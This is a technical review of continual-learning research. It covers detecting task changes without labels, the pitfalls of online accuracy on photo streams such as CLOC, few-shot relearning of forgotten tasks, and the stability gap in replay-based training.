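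*A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2020) presents CN-DPM, a method built from components called experts, each with a classifier and a model of what its inputs look like. A new image goes to the expert whose input model fits it best. Images that fit no expert well go into a short-term memory, and CN-DPM trains a new expert only when this memory is full, so a single odd image cannot create one. CN-DPM beat earlier methods in several task-free settings, but the paper identifies choosing the right expert as the method's main bottleneck.

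*TAME*, by Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues, detects changes from the loss instead. It smooths the active expert's loss and compares it with a threshold set three standard deviations above the mean of that expert's last 100 losses. If the smoothed loss crosses the threshold, the system tries the other experts and switches to one whose own loss is still normal, or adds a new expert if there is none. When the second task of split MNIST came back after the third, the system returned to the second expert.

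For the final test, TAME trains a separate selector network on a random sample of stored images. Zhu and colleagues report these final average accuracies, with no task labels in training or testing:

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Gradient Descent | 19.0% | 79.2% | 3.8% |
| CN-DPM | 94.2% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| TAME | 98.6% | 87.3% | 62.4% |

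This is good evidence that separate experts can prevent forgetting where a single network fails. It is weaker evidence about learning from a live stream, because the experts made 10 passes over each MNIST task and 200 over each CIFAR-100 task, which gave the loss plenty of time to settle between changes. The selector also had up to 7,500 stored images, and the comparison did not include plain replay from a buffer of that size. On CIFAR-100 the selector chose the right expert for only about 62% of images, so most errors probably came from choosing the wrong one.

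Gunasekara, Gomes and colleagues, in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Online Domain Incremental Continual Learning*, separately measured how much accuracy their system, ODIN, lost from detecting task changes and from choosing which frozen copies of its network to use. ODIN freezes a copy at the end of each task and uses a simple classifier to weight the copies. Averaged over three image streams, its accuracy was 0.72 when it was given the task at test time, 0.63 when it had to weight the copies itself but was given the boundaries in training, and 0.55 when it also had to detect the boundaries. Detection and selection therefore reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

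### Detecting tasks inside a language model

In *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare tasks by how they would change a pre-trained language model. Their method, FiUni, builds on Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses.

For a few layers of the frozen pre-trained model, FiUni runs a small batch of text through and records the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. It then finds the four or eight directions along which each of these varies most. These directions roughly describe which changes to the layer matter most for that text. The overlap between two batches is

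s = (1/r) ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²

where the r columns of U₁ and U₂ are the main directions of each batch. The score is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are all at right angles. FiUni computes it for inputs and gradients separately and averages the two.

For each new batch, FiUni finds the stored task with the highest overlap. On the language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rules were:

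- At 0.7 or above, it continues training the low-rank correction that belongs to that task.
- Between 0.6 and 0.7, it adds a few directions to that correction.
- Below 0.6, it creates a new correction.

FiUni reuses or creates a correction only when two batches in a row agree, and after adding anything it waits a set number of steps before it can add again. At test time the model uses the sum of all the corrections, so it doesn't have to choose an expert.

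The tasks FiUni detected often differed from the labelled ones. It reused its correction for Yelp reviews when Amazon reviews arrived, and it expanded its correction for one language-inference dataset when another arrived. It also started new corrections at some changes that barely affected the loss, which a method based only on the loss would probably miss.

Han and colleagues tested FiUni on streams of 4, 15 and 8 tasks. The table gives average final scores for Llama 3.1 and for T5-large, an older and smaller model.

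| Method | T5, 4 tasks | T5, 15 tasks | T5, 8 tasks | Llama, 4 tasks | Llama, 15 tasks | Llama, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA, trained in sequence | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| The same with replay, told the boundaries | 73.3 | 73.6 | 34.0 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| SpaRTA, told the boundaries | 72.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 31.3 |
| FiUni | 75.0 | 68.3 | 32.9 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 55.2 |

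FiUni did best on Llama, especially on the eight-task stream, which includes code completion, mathematics and meeting summaries. But on the four-task stream it was only three points ahead of a single LoRA with no protection, so there was little forgetting to prevent. On T5, replay beat FiUni by five points over 15 tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that T5, the smaller model, ran out of room for new directions.

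Each dataset appears only once in these streams, so the streams test whether FiUni can reuse knowledge for a similar task, but not whether it recognises the same task when it returns. The thresholds and waiting times differ between models, and some waiting times also differ between streams, so FiUni has the same tuning problem as Continual-MAML.

### Delay and false alarms

Any detector needs a threshold for how much evidence counts as a change. If the threshold is too low, the detector will mistake odd items for changes, and if it is too high, the learner will keep using and training the wrong model after a real change.

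In the worked example, if the app switches when its estimated probability of a change passes 0.9, it switches after the second skip. If it assumed that changes were ten times rarer, the probability would be 0.04 after the first skip, 0.62 after the second and 0.99 after the third, so it would switch after the third. It would take one song longer to respond to each real change, but it would be less likely to switch by mistake when someone else uses the listener's phone for two songs.

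TAME's smoothing also reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the losses vary normally, an unsmoothed loss crosses a line three standard deviations above its mean by chance about once in 740 batches, and each false alarm may create an unnecessary expert. TAME gives each new loss a weight of 0.2 in the smoothed value, which almost eliminates false alarms. But after a real jump of four standard deviations, the smoothed loss needs seven batches to cross the line, even if the line doesn't move. During the first six, TAME trains the old expert on 768 images of the wrong task. The delay therefore causes errors now and damages the memory that the learner will need when the old task returns.

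*Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces LEEDS, a method with fast and slow weights. LEEDS detects a task change when the fast weights' loss on a new batch exceeds a fixed threshold, and then returns to the slow weights. It also uses the network's outputs to estimate whether the new data resemble the pre-training tasks. LEEDS updates the slow weights once for familiar tasks and with every batch for unfamiliar ones.

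Sow and colleagues compared LEEDS with a version of Continual-MAML that also detects changes, and with MAML, which returns to its slow weights at every step. On Tiered-ImageNet, with tasks that lasted ten steps on average, LEEDS scored 66.1%, Continual-MAML 63.8% and MAML 62.4%. With tasks of four steps, the scores were 64.5%, 61.3% and 62.5%, so Continual-MAML did worse than MAML, which has no detector. Sow and colleagues say that Continual-MAML can raise too many alarms because it compares successive losses. They measured all these scores after the model had adapted to labelled data from the same step, so the scores leave out most of the harm from a late alarm.

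LEEDS has a proven regret bound with one part for learning the tasks and one for detection errors. Similar tasks are easier to learn, but changes between them are harder to detect. The amount of data needed per step to keep detection errors under control grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in expected loss between the wrong model and the right one. If the gap halves, the learner needs four times as much data. However, when the gap is small, using the wrong model does little immediate harm because it raises the expected loss only slightly.

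### Gradual drift

Loss-based detectors can miss gradual drift completely. According to *Hierarchically Gated Experts for Efficient Online Continual Learning* (2024), TAME and similar methods rely on a large, sustained rise in the loss at a hard boundary. If the data change slowly, a model that is still training adapts as they change, and its loss may never rise much.

TAME's rule can miss a change even when the loss rises. Suppose the loss goes up by the same amount δ with every batch for longer than the 100-batch window. The smoothed loss is then about 46δ above the window's mean. But the steady rise also spreads out the losses in the window, so the threshold, which is three standard deviations above the mean, is about 87δ above it. The smoothed loss stays below the threshold however large δ is. The plateau rule of online Memory Aware Synapses also fails under slow drift.

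Undetected drift also overwrites what was learned on the old task. The active expert adapts to each small change, and by the time the data look clearly different, no expert retains what was learned at the start. A fixed reference should help. FiUni compares each batch with stored directions computed on the frozen pre-trained model, so a series of small changes can still add up to a low overlap. But Han and colleagues joined whole datasets end to end, so they did not test slow drift.

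MOCA may also handle gradual drift better than a hard threshold does. As the data drift, the models that learned from long runs predict worse, so MOCA's belief about the run length should shift towards shorter runs. Harrison and colleagues describe MOCA as a sliding window that infers its own best length. The sine waves, coloured digits and photographs in their experiments all changed abruptly, so this advantage is a reasonable expectation but untested.

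### Why some methods never detect anything

A learner that never decides whether a task has changed cannot raise a false alarm. Replay from a reservoir buffer works this way, and in Gunasekara and colleagues' experiments it averaged 0.56, against 0.55 for ODIN with its own detector. But replay was ahead by about nine points on rotated digits and on photographs of objects from several recording sessions, and ODIN was ahead by 17 points on rotated CIFAR-10 images. ODIN stores no old images, so it is also useful where privacy rules forbid keeping them.

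The case for replay is strongest when one model can fit all the tasks. When labels conflict between tasks, the learner has to infer the context, but it does not need to find the task boundaries. The models proposed by He and colleagues do not detect boundaries, and neither does a mixture like MOLe, although MOLe still has to decide when to add a component.

Explicit detection is most useful when tasks change abruptly, conflict with each other and last much longer than the detection delay. TAME's smoothing can take seven batches to register a moderate jump, which is a short delay in a task of several thousand batches. In the OSAKA streams where tasks lasted ten steps on average, the same delay would take up most of a typical task.

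## Does high accuracy on a live stream show fast adaptation?

Researchers can compute cumulative online accuracy on data that nobody has divided into tasks, such as the photographs people upload to a website. A learner that adapts quickly to every change will score well, but a high score doesn't prove fast adaptation. Neighbouring items in a real stream often have the same label, so a learner can also do well by repeating the labels it has just seen.

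### Thirty-nine million photographs

Zhipeng Cai, Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun introduced a widely used stream of this kind, CLOC (Continual LOCalization), in 2021. It contains about 39 million Flickr photographs in chronological order, and the model must predict which of 712 regions of the world each one comes from. For each batch, the model predicts the regions, then receives the correct answers and trains on them. Its score is its cumulative online accuracy.

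The data change so much over time that ordinary training on shuffled photographs reached only 10% to 20% accuracy on held-out ones. Cai and colleagues also tested the final model's retention on held-out photographs from the whole stream. Methods that predicted the next photographs well did badly on this test. In a 2022 follow-up, the same three researchers attributed this to an inherent trade-off between stability and plasticity.

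### When the stream does not wait

The usual evaluation method pauses the stream while the model trains. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the stream running. Its example is a system that checks Twitter posts, which arrive at 350,000 a minute. If the system needs ten minutes to train on one minute's posts, an outdated model will have to check the roughly 3.1 million new posts that arrive in the meantime.

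In their protocol, each method has a relative cost k, which is its training computation divided by that of simple replay. The model predicts every batch, but it finishes an update only once every k steps and skips the batches in between. Simple replay takes one gradient step per batch, on 128 new images and 128 stored ones, and has a cost of 1 by definition. These are the scores on CLOC with 40,000 stored images:

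| Method | What it adds to simple replay | Relative cost | Cumulative online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | – | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | A separate loss for new and stored images | 1 | 19.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | A penalty for departing from an earlier model's outputs | 4/3 | 18.7% |
| Riemannian Walk | A penalty on changing important weights | 2 | 16.1% |
| PoLRS (by Cai and colleagues) | Three copies of the model, to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
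| MIR | A search for the most useful stored images to replay | 5/2 | 11.9% |
| GSS | A search for a varied set of images to store | 6 | 9.1% |

The ranking roughly follows how much computation each method uses. When the stream waited for every method, Riemannian Walk beat simple replay, but it used twice the computation. When Ghunaim and colleagues gave simple replay extra gradient steps to match each other method's computation, it beat all of them, including PoLRS by 9.5 points and GSS by 17.

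Simple replay still beat each rival when it was slowed down to skip as many batches as that rival, but its lead over GSS shrank from 11 points to at most 3.5. Most of GSS's deficit on the fast stream therefore came from its delay. A learner that needs few examples but a lot of computation for each one can still be slow to adapt.

### Repeating the last label

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a "blind" classifier that ignores the photographs and predicts the most common label among the last few items. On CLOC, it did best using the last ten labels, scoring 17%, compared with 2% for random guessing. On CGLM, a stream of 460,000 landmark photographs from Wikimedia Commons with 10,788 classes, it scored 50% by repeating the last label, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

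People tend to upload several photographs of the same place together. If runs of identical labels have an average length of L, then repeating the last label fails once per run and is right with probability

1 − 1/L

Repeating the previous label scores 50% on CGLM, which means that photographs with the same label come in runs of two on average. The same rule scores 12% on CLOC, where the average run is about 1.14 photographs, so looking back over ten labels helps there.

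Four of the seven methods in the real-time test on CLOC scored less than the blind classifier's 17%, and simple replay beat it by only three points. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks in that test updated at most once per batch of 128 photographs, while the blind classifier used labels up to the previous photograph. Still, a score of 20% on CLOC is weak evidence that a model has learned much about places.

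Cai and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by scoring only the photographs from the first new album in each batch, which removes some of the short-term repetition. Later studies mostly dropped this filter.

Hammoud and colleagues then built a neural network, OverAdapt, to exploit the repetition as far as possible. It trains only its last layer, and only on the most recent photographs. Its other layers were pre-trained on a billion Instagram images and stay frozen. The table compares OverAdapt with a network that trains all its layers on a uniform random sample of everything seen so far.

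| | Online accuracy, CGLM | Retention, CGLM | Online accuracy, CLOC | Retention, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Full network, uniform replay | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

Online accuracy alone makes OverAdapt look like a better fast learner than it is. It beat the best earlier method on CGLM by more than 30 points, and it used the photographs, since it scored 32 points more than the blind classifier there. But it mostly learned to tell apart the few landmarks in the latest uploads, and it lost almost all of that ability by the end of the stream.

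### Testing further ahead

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to test the model on items that come a little later, after the repetition has died out. They call this near-future accuracy:

(1/T) Σ 1[f_t(x_(t+1+S)) = y_(t+1+S)]

Here f_t is the model after it has trained on item t, T is the number of predictions, and the bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. S is the number of items skipped between training and prediction, and S = 0 gives the ordinary online accuracy. The paper uses the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that the data change as little as possible between training and prediction. This gave S = 256 for CGLM and S = 16,384 for CLOC. If CLOC's photographs were spread evenly over a decade, 16,384 of them would cover about a day and a half.

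Under the new measure, networks that trained only on recent photographs lost about 70 points on CGLM and at least 20 points on CLOC. Networks that replayed a uniform sample of the past scored about the same as before, which put them far ahead.

The researchers next compared five methods under near-future accuracy. All five could store the whole stream, but they had a fixed budget of computation.

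- With ten updates per batch on CGLM and five on CLOC, the winner was CosineFC, which comes from research on preventing forgetting. It replays old data and replaces the network's last layer with one that compares directions instead of sizes. It scored 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC, and it retained 77% on CGLM.
- With one update per batch, a nearest-neighbour lookup on frozen features led on CGLM with 29%. On CLOC, CosineFC and simple replay were level at about 13%.

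The paper concludes that retention and adaptation are closely linked, and that the apparent trade-off between them comes largely from methods that overfit to the latest labels. The evidence supports this when a learner has plenty of computation and can store everything, but it is weaker elsewhere. Another result in the paper complicates the conclusion. When half of each training batch came from the latest photographs and half from the whole past, near-future accuracy on CLOC was well above that of uniform replay, but retention was about half as high. Favouring recent data can therefore improve accuracy even on photographs too far ahead for repeated labels to help, while still increasing forgetting.

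Near-future accuracy also gives no credit for adapting to changes that last less than S items, because it equals the online accuracy of a learner whose labels arrive S items late. Suppose the music app from the earlier example gets each response 25 songs late, while the listener's mood still switches every 50 songs. The recalling app, which needs two responses to identify a mood, now predicts correctly only from the 28th song of each stretch. It is right on 23 songs out of 50, or 46%, down from 96%. The frozen app stays at 50%, so an app that never learns scores higher than one that adapts almost at once.

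Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that near-future accuracy definitively measures rapid adaptation. They also removed only the repetition in the labels, and neighbouring photographs may still resemble each other in ways that are harder to isolate.

### Transformers that read the recent past

The highest scores on CLOC come from a method that deliberately uses recent labels. In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) give a transformer the features and labels of the last few hundred photographs and have it predict the label of the next one. Its attention mechanism compares the new photograph with the earlier ones and draws on the labels of those that match. Meanwhile, gradient descent trains the transformer's parameters on the stream and on replayed stretches of its past. The window of recent items acts like fast weights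 alongside the parameters, which act like slow weights.

On the stream without the album filter, the best earlier results were 38% with frozen pre-trained features and 37% with features trained on the stream. The transformer reached 59% with the same kind of frozen features, 70% with better ones, and 67% when trained from scratch.

Two of the paper's control experiments bear on how much of this is fast adaptation. A transformer that saw the recent labels but no photographs scored 18%, about the same as the blind classifier. One that saw the current photograph but nothing from the recent past scored 19%. Both scores are far below 59%, so the model must be using recent photographs and their labels to interpret the new one. It may be recognising that the new photograph belongs to the same trip as one from a minute ago, or it may be doing something more general.

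Another experiment in the paper shows more clearly that the transformer learned to adapt quickly. Bornschein and colleagues built a stream of 100 unmarked tasks from images of handwritten characters. Each task picked ten of 47 characters at random and assigned them to ten labels at random. The images came in random order, so repeating the last label would have scored about 10%. The transformer struggled for the first 10 to 20 tasks, but after about 30 it needed only a few examples of a new task to predict accurately. Without replay, it usually failed to learn this skill.

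This is harder to show cleanly on CLOC. Enlarging the window improved the score up to about 512 photographs, and CLOC's labels repeat over distances of up to 16,384. If labels arrived 16,384 photographs late, everything in the window would be out of date, and the score would probably drop sharply. The slow weights also contribute, since freezing them still lowered accuracy after ten million photographs.

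### Is it a mistake to reward the use of recent labels?

One can reply that the repetition is a real feature of the data. If a website learns the true location of each photograph soon after upload, a system that ignores albums makes avoidable errors. The music app that uses recall and the models of He and colleagues depend on recent labels to infer the context, so a measure that excluded these labels altogether would also exclude this kind of adaptation.

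Researchers who favour scoring the next item also argue against held-out tests. When data change over time, it is unclear what a fair held-out set would contain. Bornschein and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where filling in a missing week from the weeks on either side is much easier than predicting the next one. Duplicates are another problem. *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) describes a collection that holds three copies of every photograph. A model that only memorises would do almost perfectly on a held-out random tenth, because nearly every test photograph has a copy in the training data. On a stream, it would have to predict the first copy of each photograph before seeing the others.

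That is a good argument against random test sets, but only a partial defence of online accuracy. The memoriser can still reach up to 67% online accuracy by getting the second and third copies right, and it would fail on a photograph from somewhere new.

Without such repetition, the next-item score does measure learning speed. Bornschein, Li and Hutter overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, labelled each image by its red digit, and shuffled the examples. After full training, held-out tests did not clearly show whether networks did better with the red digit alone or with all three. The total loss along the stream was clearly lower with red alone, because networks that also saw the irrelevant colours learned more slowly from the first 2,000 or so examples.

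Online accuracy is a fair score for a system that will run on the same kind of stream and get its labels just as promptly. But it's poor evidence that a method learns new things quickly, unless it is reported with a blind classifier's score on that stream. Where labels come late, as they can in the factories that Feuerriegel studied, an approach like OverAdapt's would have no recent labels to copy.

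Late labels may also explain part of the real-time results. A slow method predicts with older weights, so it loses some of the benefit of repeated labels as well as the benefit of real learning. Ghunaim and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

### What researchers measured in 2025 and 2026

Cumulative online accuracy is still widely used. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes it as common in online continual learning, and also averages it within each task, which requires knowing the task boundaries. *Online-BLS* (2025) uses it for classifying data streams. *CaLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, with a running average of the scores the system gets before each update.

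Some work also counts skipped batches in the score. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) tests every method under three computing budgets and includes its predictions on the batches it had no time to train on. On CLEAR-100, a stream of photographs that shows how 100 visual concepts change over the years, the accuracy of simple replay fell from 73.1% at the highest budget to 52.2% at the lowest, where it trained on only one batch in six. *DuoCL*'s own method stayed at about 84%. It updates its classifier from running sums over every batch, which takes almost no computation, and trains the rest of the network only as the budget allows.

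Those sums give old and new photographs similar weight, so the method probably gains little from repeated labels. The paper's three metrics (online accuracy, final accuracy and the area under the accuracy curve) can't confirm this, because none of them measures accuracy a set distance ahead in the stream.

Other recent papers use held-out tests, which avoid the problem of repeated labels but are a poor measure of how quickly a model adapts. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses final average accuracy and average forgetting, although its learner works online. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) also reports accuracy on each task just after training on it, and average accuracy over the whole sequence of tests. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) uses two held-out sets, one from the pre-training data and one from the stream, to score old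 and new knowledge separately.

*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reports online accuracy, accuracy on all classes so far at regular intervals, the lowest of those interval scores, and the stability gap, which is how far accuracy on old tasks drops shortly after a switch. Which system did best depended on the measure. DER++'s lowest interval score was 6.5 points higher than that of the system that isolates new learning from the connections in use, but its online accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.0% against 97.7%.

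## Is forgotten knowledge lost, or can a few examples bring it back?

Standard tests of forgetting give a model no reminder of the old task. People also do badly on tests like that, but psychologists have known since the 1880s that someone who can't recall old material can often relearn it in much less time than it first took to learn. This relearning effect suggests a different way to test a continual learner, which is to train it on a few examples of an old task before measuring its accuracy.

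### The relearning effect

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He measured memory by savings:

savings = (L − L_t) / L

Here L is the time it first took to learn the list, and L_t is the time it took to relearn it after a delay t. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the only subject. He needed about 31 repetitions to learn a row of 13 syllables and about 21 to relearn one a day later, a saving of 32%. After 31 days he saved only 4%, while Ebbinghaus had saved 21%.

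Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give a reason to trust savings as a measure of retention. Suppose the strength of a memory grows in proportion to study time, and a fraction f of it survives the delay. If the original study time was L, restoring the missing 1 − f takes (1 − f) × L, so savings equals f, however well the person first learned the material. Murre and Dros point out that if someone can learn a list in one reading, relearning it also takes one reading, so savings can't show how much they forgot in between.

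Animals relearn quickly too. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, nine mice that had learned to blink at a signal almost stopped doing so within three sessions once the signal no longer predicted anything. When it became predictive again, they relearned the response faster than they had first learned it. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* describes faster relearning as a consistent finding. A lost response can also return without retraining when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the response, as *The computational nature of memory modification* recounts. The old association evidently survives, and the place acts as a cue.

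Fast relearning doesn't always mean that the original memory survived, though. In the human movement experiments in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, people readapted faster the second time, but the part of their adaptation that lasted over time was not relearned any faster.

### Testing a network after a few examples

*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, by Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to neural networks. The experiments used five sequences of tasks:

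| Sequence | Tasks | What each task contains |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-MNIST-5 | 5 | A pair of digits |
| Seq-CIFAR100-10 | 10 | Ten random classes of photographs |
| Seq-CIFAR100-20 | 20 | Five random classes |
| Struct-CIFAR100-20 | 20 | Five related classes, so different tasks have little in common |
| Rot-MNIST-20 | 20 | All ten digits, rotated about 20° further in each task |

The researchers trained networks on each sequence with plain gradient descent, simple replay, DER++, EWC, A-GEM and MER, a replay method that uses meta-learning to align the gradients of new and stored examples. They saved the network after every task, then trained each saved network for ten gradient steps on k examples of one task and tested it on held-out images of that task. They did this for every past and future task with k = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which makes 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests for each 20-task sequence.

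With no examples, plain training often scored close to chance on earlier tasks, while methods that replayed old images throughout training kept nearly all their accuracy. With five examples, plain training recovered most of what it had lost and came close to the replay methods. The same few examples helped much less on tasks the network had never learned, so it must have kept something useful from its earlier training. Inamdar and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was at least partly a failure of retrieval.

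The comparison between old and new tasks is not quite even, because the k examples came from each task's training set. The network had already trained on the old tasks' examples, for 50 passes in the CIFAR-100 sequences, but had never seen those from future tasks. Some of the old tasks' advantage may therefore be specific to those images. The step size also varied between methods, which may account for part of the difference between them. On Seq-CIFAR100-20, the step size during recovery was 0.2 for plain training and EWC but 0.03 for DER++ and A-GEM. Neither point is enough to explain a jump from near chance to near the best earlier accuracy.

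The tests on future tasks showed something that the usual measure of plasticity misses. That measure is accuracy on a task right after full training on it, and all the methods scored about the same on it. After ten examples of a future task, they differed clearly:

- EWC adapted well on the five digit pairs, but on the 20-task sequences it became worse at learning new tasks as training went on. This happened even on the rotated digits, where the tasks have a lot in common.
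- Plain training and the replay methods improved slightly over Seq-CIFAR100-20.
- A-GEM did well when tasks had little in common and worse when they overlapped.

On the rotated digits, almost every method improved towards the end. Each of the twenty tasks rotates the digits by a further 20°, which takes them slightly more than once around the circle, so the last two tasks nearly repeat the first two. The improvement therefore probably reflects recovering old tasks as much as an ability to learn new ones.

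### Scoring the speed of recovery

Accuracy after k examples depends on the choice of k. Chaudhry and colleagues, who introduced A-GEM, proposed the learning curve area, which averages over all values up to K:

LCA_K = (Z_0 + Z_1 + … + Z_K) / (K + 1)

Here Z_k is the average accuracy after k examples. Inamdar and colleagues object that this measures how good a model is over the whole range, and not how quickly it improves. Their alternative is SAUCE, the scaled area under the adaptation curve. It first rescales the losses l_k so that the model's worst loss becomes 1 and its best becomes 0:

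e_k = (l_k − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

It then takes the area under the rescaled curve and divides by the range of k. When the tests cover every k from 0 to K, this is

SAUCE = (1/K) × Σ (e_k + e_(k+1)) / 2

with the sum running from k = 0 to K − 1. A lower score means faster adaptation. (The formula printed in the paper rescales after adding up the area, which can give values above 1. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

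The table shows three invented models, with the error rate as the loss.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | LCA | SAUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 56% | 68% | 74% | 80% | 59.6% | 0.30 |
| Model B | 20% | 26% | 38% | 56% | 80% | 44.0% | 0.625 |
| Model C | 70% | 71% | 73% | 76% | 80% | 74.0% | 0.625 |

Models A and B start and end at the same accuracy, but A improves sooner. A's rescaled errors are 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so its SAUCE is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30. B's are 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, so its SAUCE is (0.95 + 0.8 + 0.55 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.625. A ranks ahead of B on both scores.

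Model C is at least as accurate as A at every k, yet its SAUCE is as poor as B's, because SAUCE doesn't account for how much a model had left to learn. Replay methods had worse SAUCE scores than plain training, and Inamdar and colleagues suggest that replay may be the wrong choice when few examples are available. But on old tasks a replay method starts close to its best accuracy, as model C does, so a poor score there may just mean that it had forgotten little. SAUCE is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies.

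### Training on tasks that have not arrived yet

None of the six methods adapted much faster late in a sequence than early on. Inamdar and colleagues tried to change this by adding a step before each task, which they call foresight meta-learning. The step takes five examples per class from each of the next L tasks (three tasks in most sequences) and makes a MAML update to the current weights θ_t:

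θ′_t = θ_t − β ∇ Σ L_i(U_k(θ_t))

The sum runs over the next L tasks, U_k stands for adapting to the few examples of task i, and L_i is the loss on other examples of that task. The method then trains on task t + 1 as usual, but starts from θ′_t.

This improved accuracy on tasks beyond the next three for most methods, and sometimes on old tasks too. It didn't help on Struct-CIFAR100-20, where tasks share little. On both 20-task CIFAR-100 sequences, SAUCE improved steadily as training went on, but the average gain was small. On the rotated digits, MAML did better than plain fine-tuning on the same future examples, so the benefit doesn't come only from seeing extra data.

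The method needs examples of future tasks, which a learner on a live stream doesn't have. The paper's solution is to delay training. When task t + 3 arrives, the model has trained only up to task t, and it uses the examples that have come in since. The model is therefore always three tasks behind, and somebody has to mark where the tasks begin. If a music listener's mood changes every 50 songs, the app would be about 150 songs out of date.

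### Accuracy that drops and comes back

Methods that prevent forgetting also depend on relearning. Researchers missed this for years because they tested only at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained a network with replay and tested it after every update. When a new task began, accuracy on old tasks fell sharply and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

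De Lange and colleagues trained a network on 20 tasks from MiniImagenet and recorded the lowest accuracy that each earlier task fell to after the network had learned it. These minimums averaged 0.5%, so the network failed almost completely on nearly every old task at some point, yet its final average accuracy was 32.9%. The gap between final and minimum accuracy grows when tasks are less alike. In a sequence of three tasks with rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80° lowered final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but lowered the average minimum from 94.3% to 69.2%.

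This happens because replay takes effect late. When a task begins, the network already fits the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the new task alone determines the first updates. The replay gradient grows only after these updates have raised the loss on the stored examples, which the network then relearns. EWC has the same weakness, because its penalty has no gradient until the weights have moved. De Lange and colleagues also found a gap with EWC, Learning without Forgetting and GEM.

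A larger buffer doesn't remove the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the gap occurs even when the network keeps training on all the old data along with the new. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists further cases, including continued pre-training of language models and sequences whose tasks all come from the same distribution.

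Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the stability gap in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents learned three versions of a simple control problem, each with differently transformed inputs, and kept access to all earlier versions. All four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop in performance after at least one switch. The researchers also tested weights on the straight line between the network before each switch and the network after it. With two of the algorithms, performance on the first task dropped along that line too. With the other two, it stayed high along the line, although it had dropped deeply during training.

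So a path without the drop sometimes exists, but it is hard to make training follow it. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, reduced the drop on image tasks by adjusting the network's gain during training, while keeping accuracy competitive.

Temporary forgetting does the most harm when the model is still needed for old tasks. If a factory's model starts training on a new product, its predictions for all the other products may be poor for a while, even with full replay. The factory could avoid this by running the old model until the new one has recovered, but it would need a way to tell when that happens.

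### Hidden or erased?

In the stability gap, a model regains its old accuracy by training on old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a case in which accuracy partly returns without that data. They trained a small language model on facts about fictional people, such as their home towns, and then fine-tuned it only on new people, using answers from one half of the possible answers. Recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly returned as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

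Their explanation is that the model represents all questions about home towns similarly, so early training on the new facts shifts all these representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. This masks the old answers but leaves most of the differences between the old facts intact. Later training has to separate the new facts from one another, and the common shift hinders this because the network rescales its representations to a fixed size. Training then reduces the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, which causes the slow erosion. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the erosion remained.

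Training doesn't always undo the shift. In OLMo 2, a pre-trained model with a billion parameters, recall of the old facts came back when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but never when they were about real products, whose type hints at who makes them. The shift kept helping the model with the product facts, so training didn't remove it. Even in the product case, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts.

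That result may not hold widely. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports a similar repair in another setting without replay. Removing the shared part of the change recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and removing all of it left forgetting about the same and damaged what the model had newly learned. So whether forgotten knowledge is hidden or erased seems to depend on the model and the new data.

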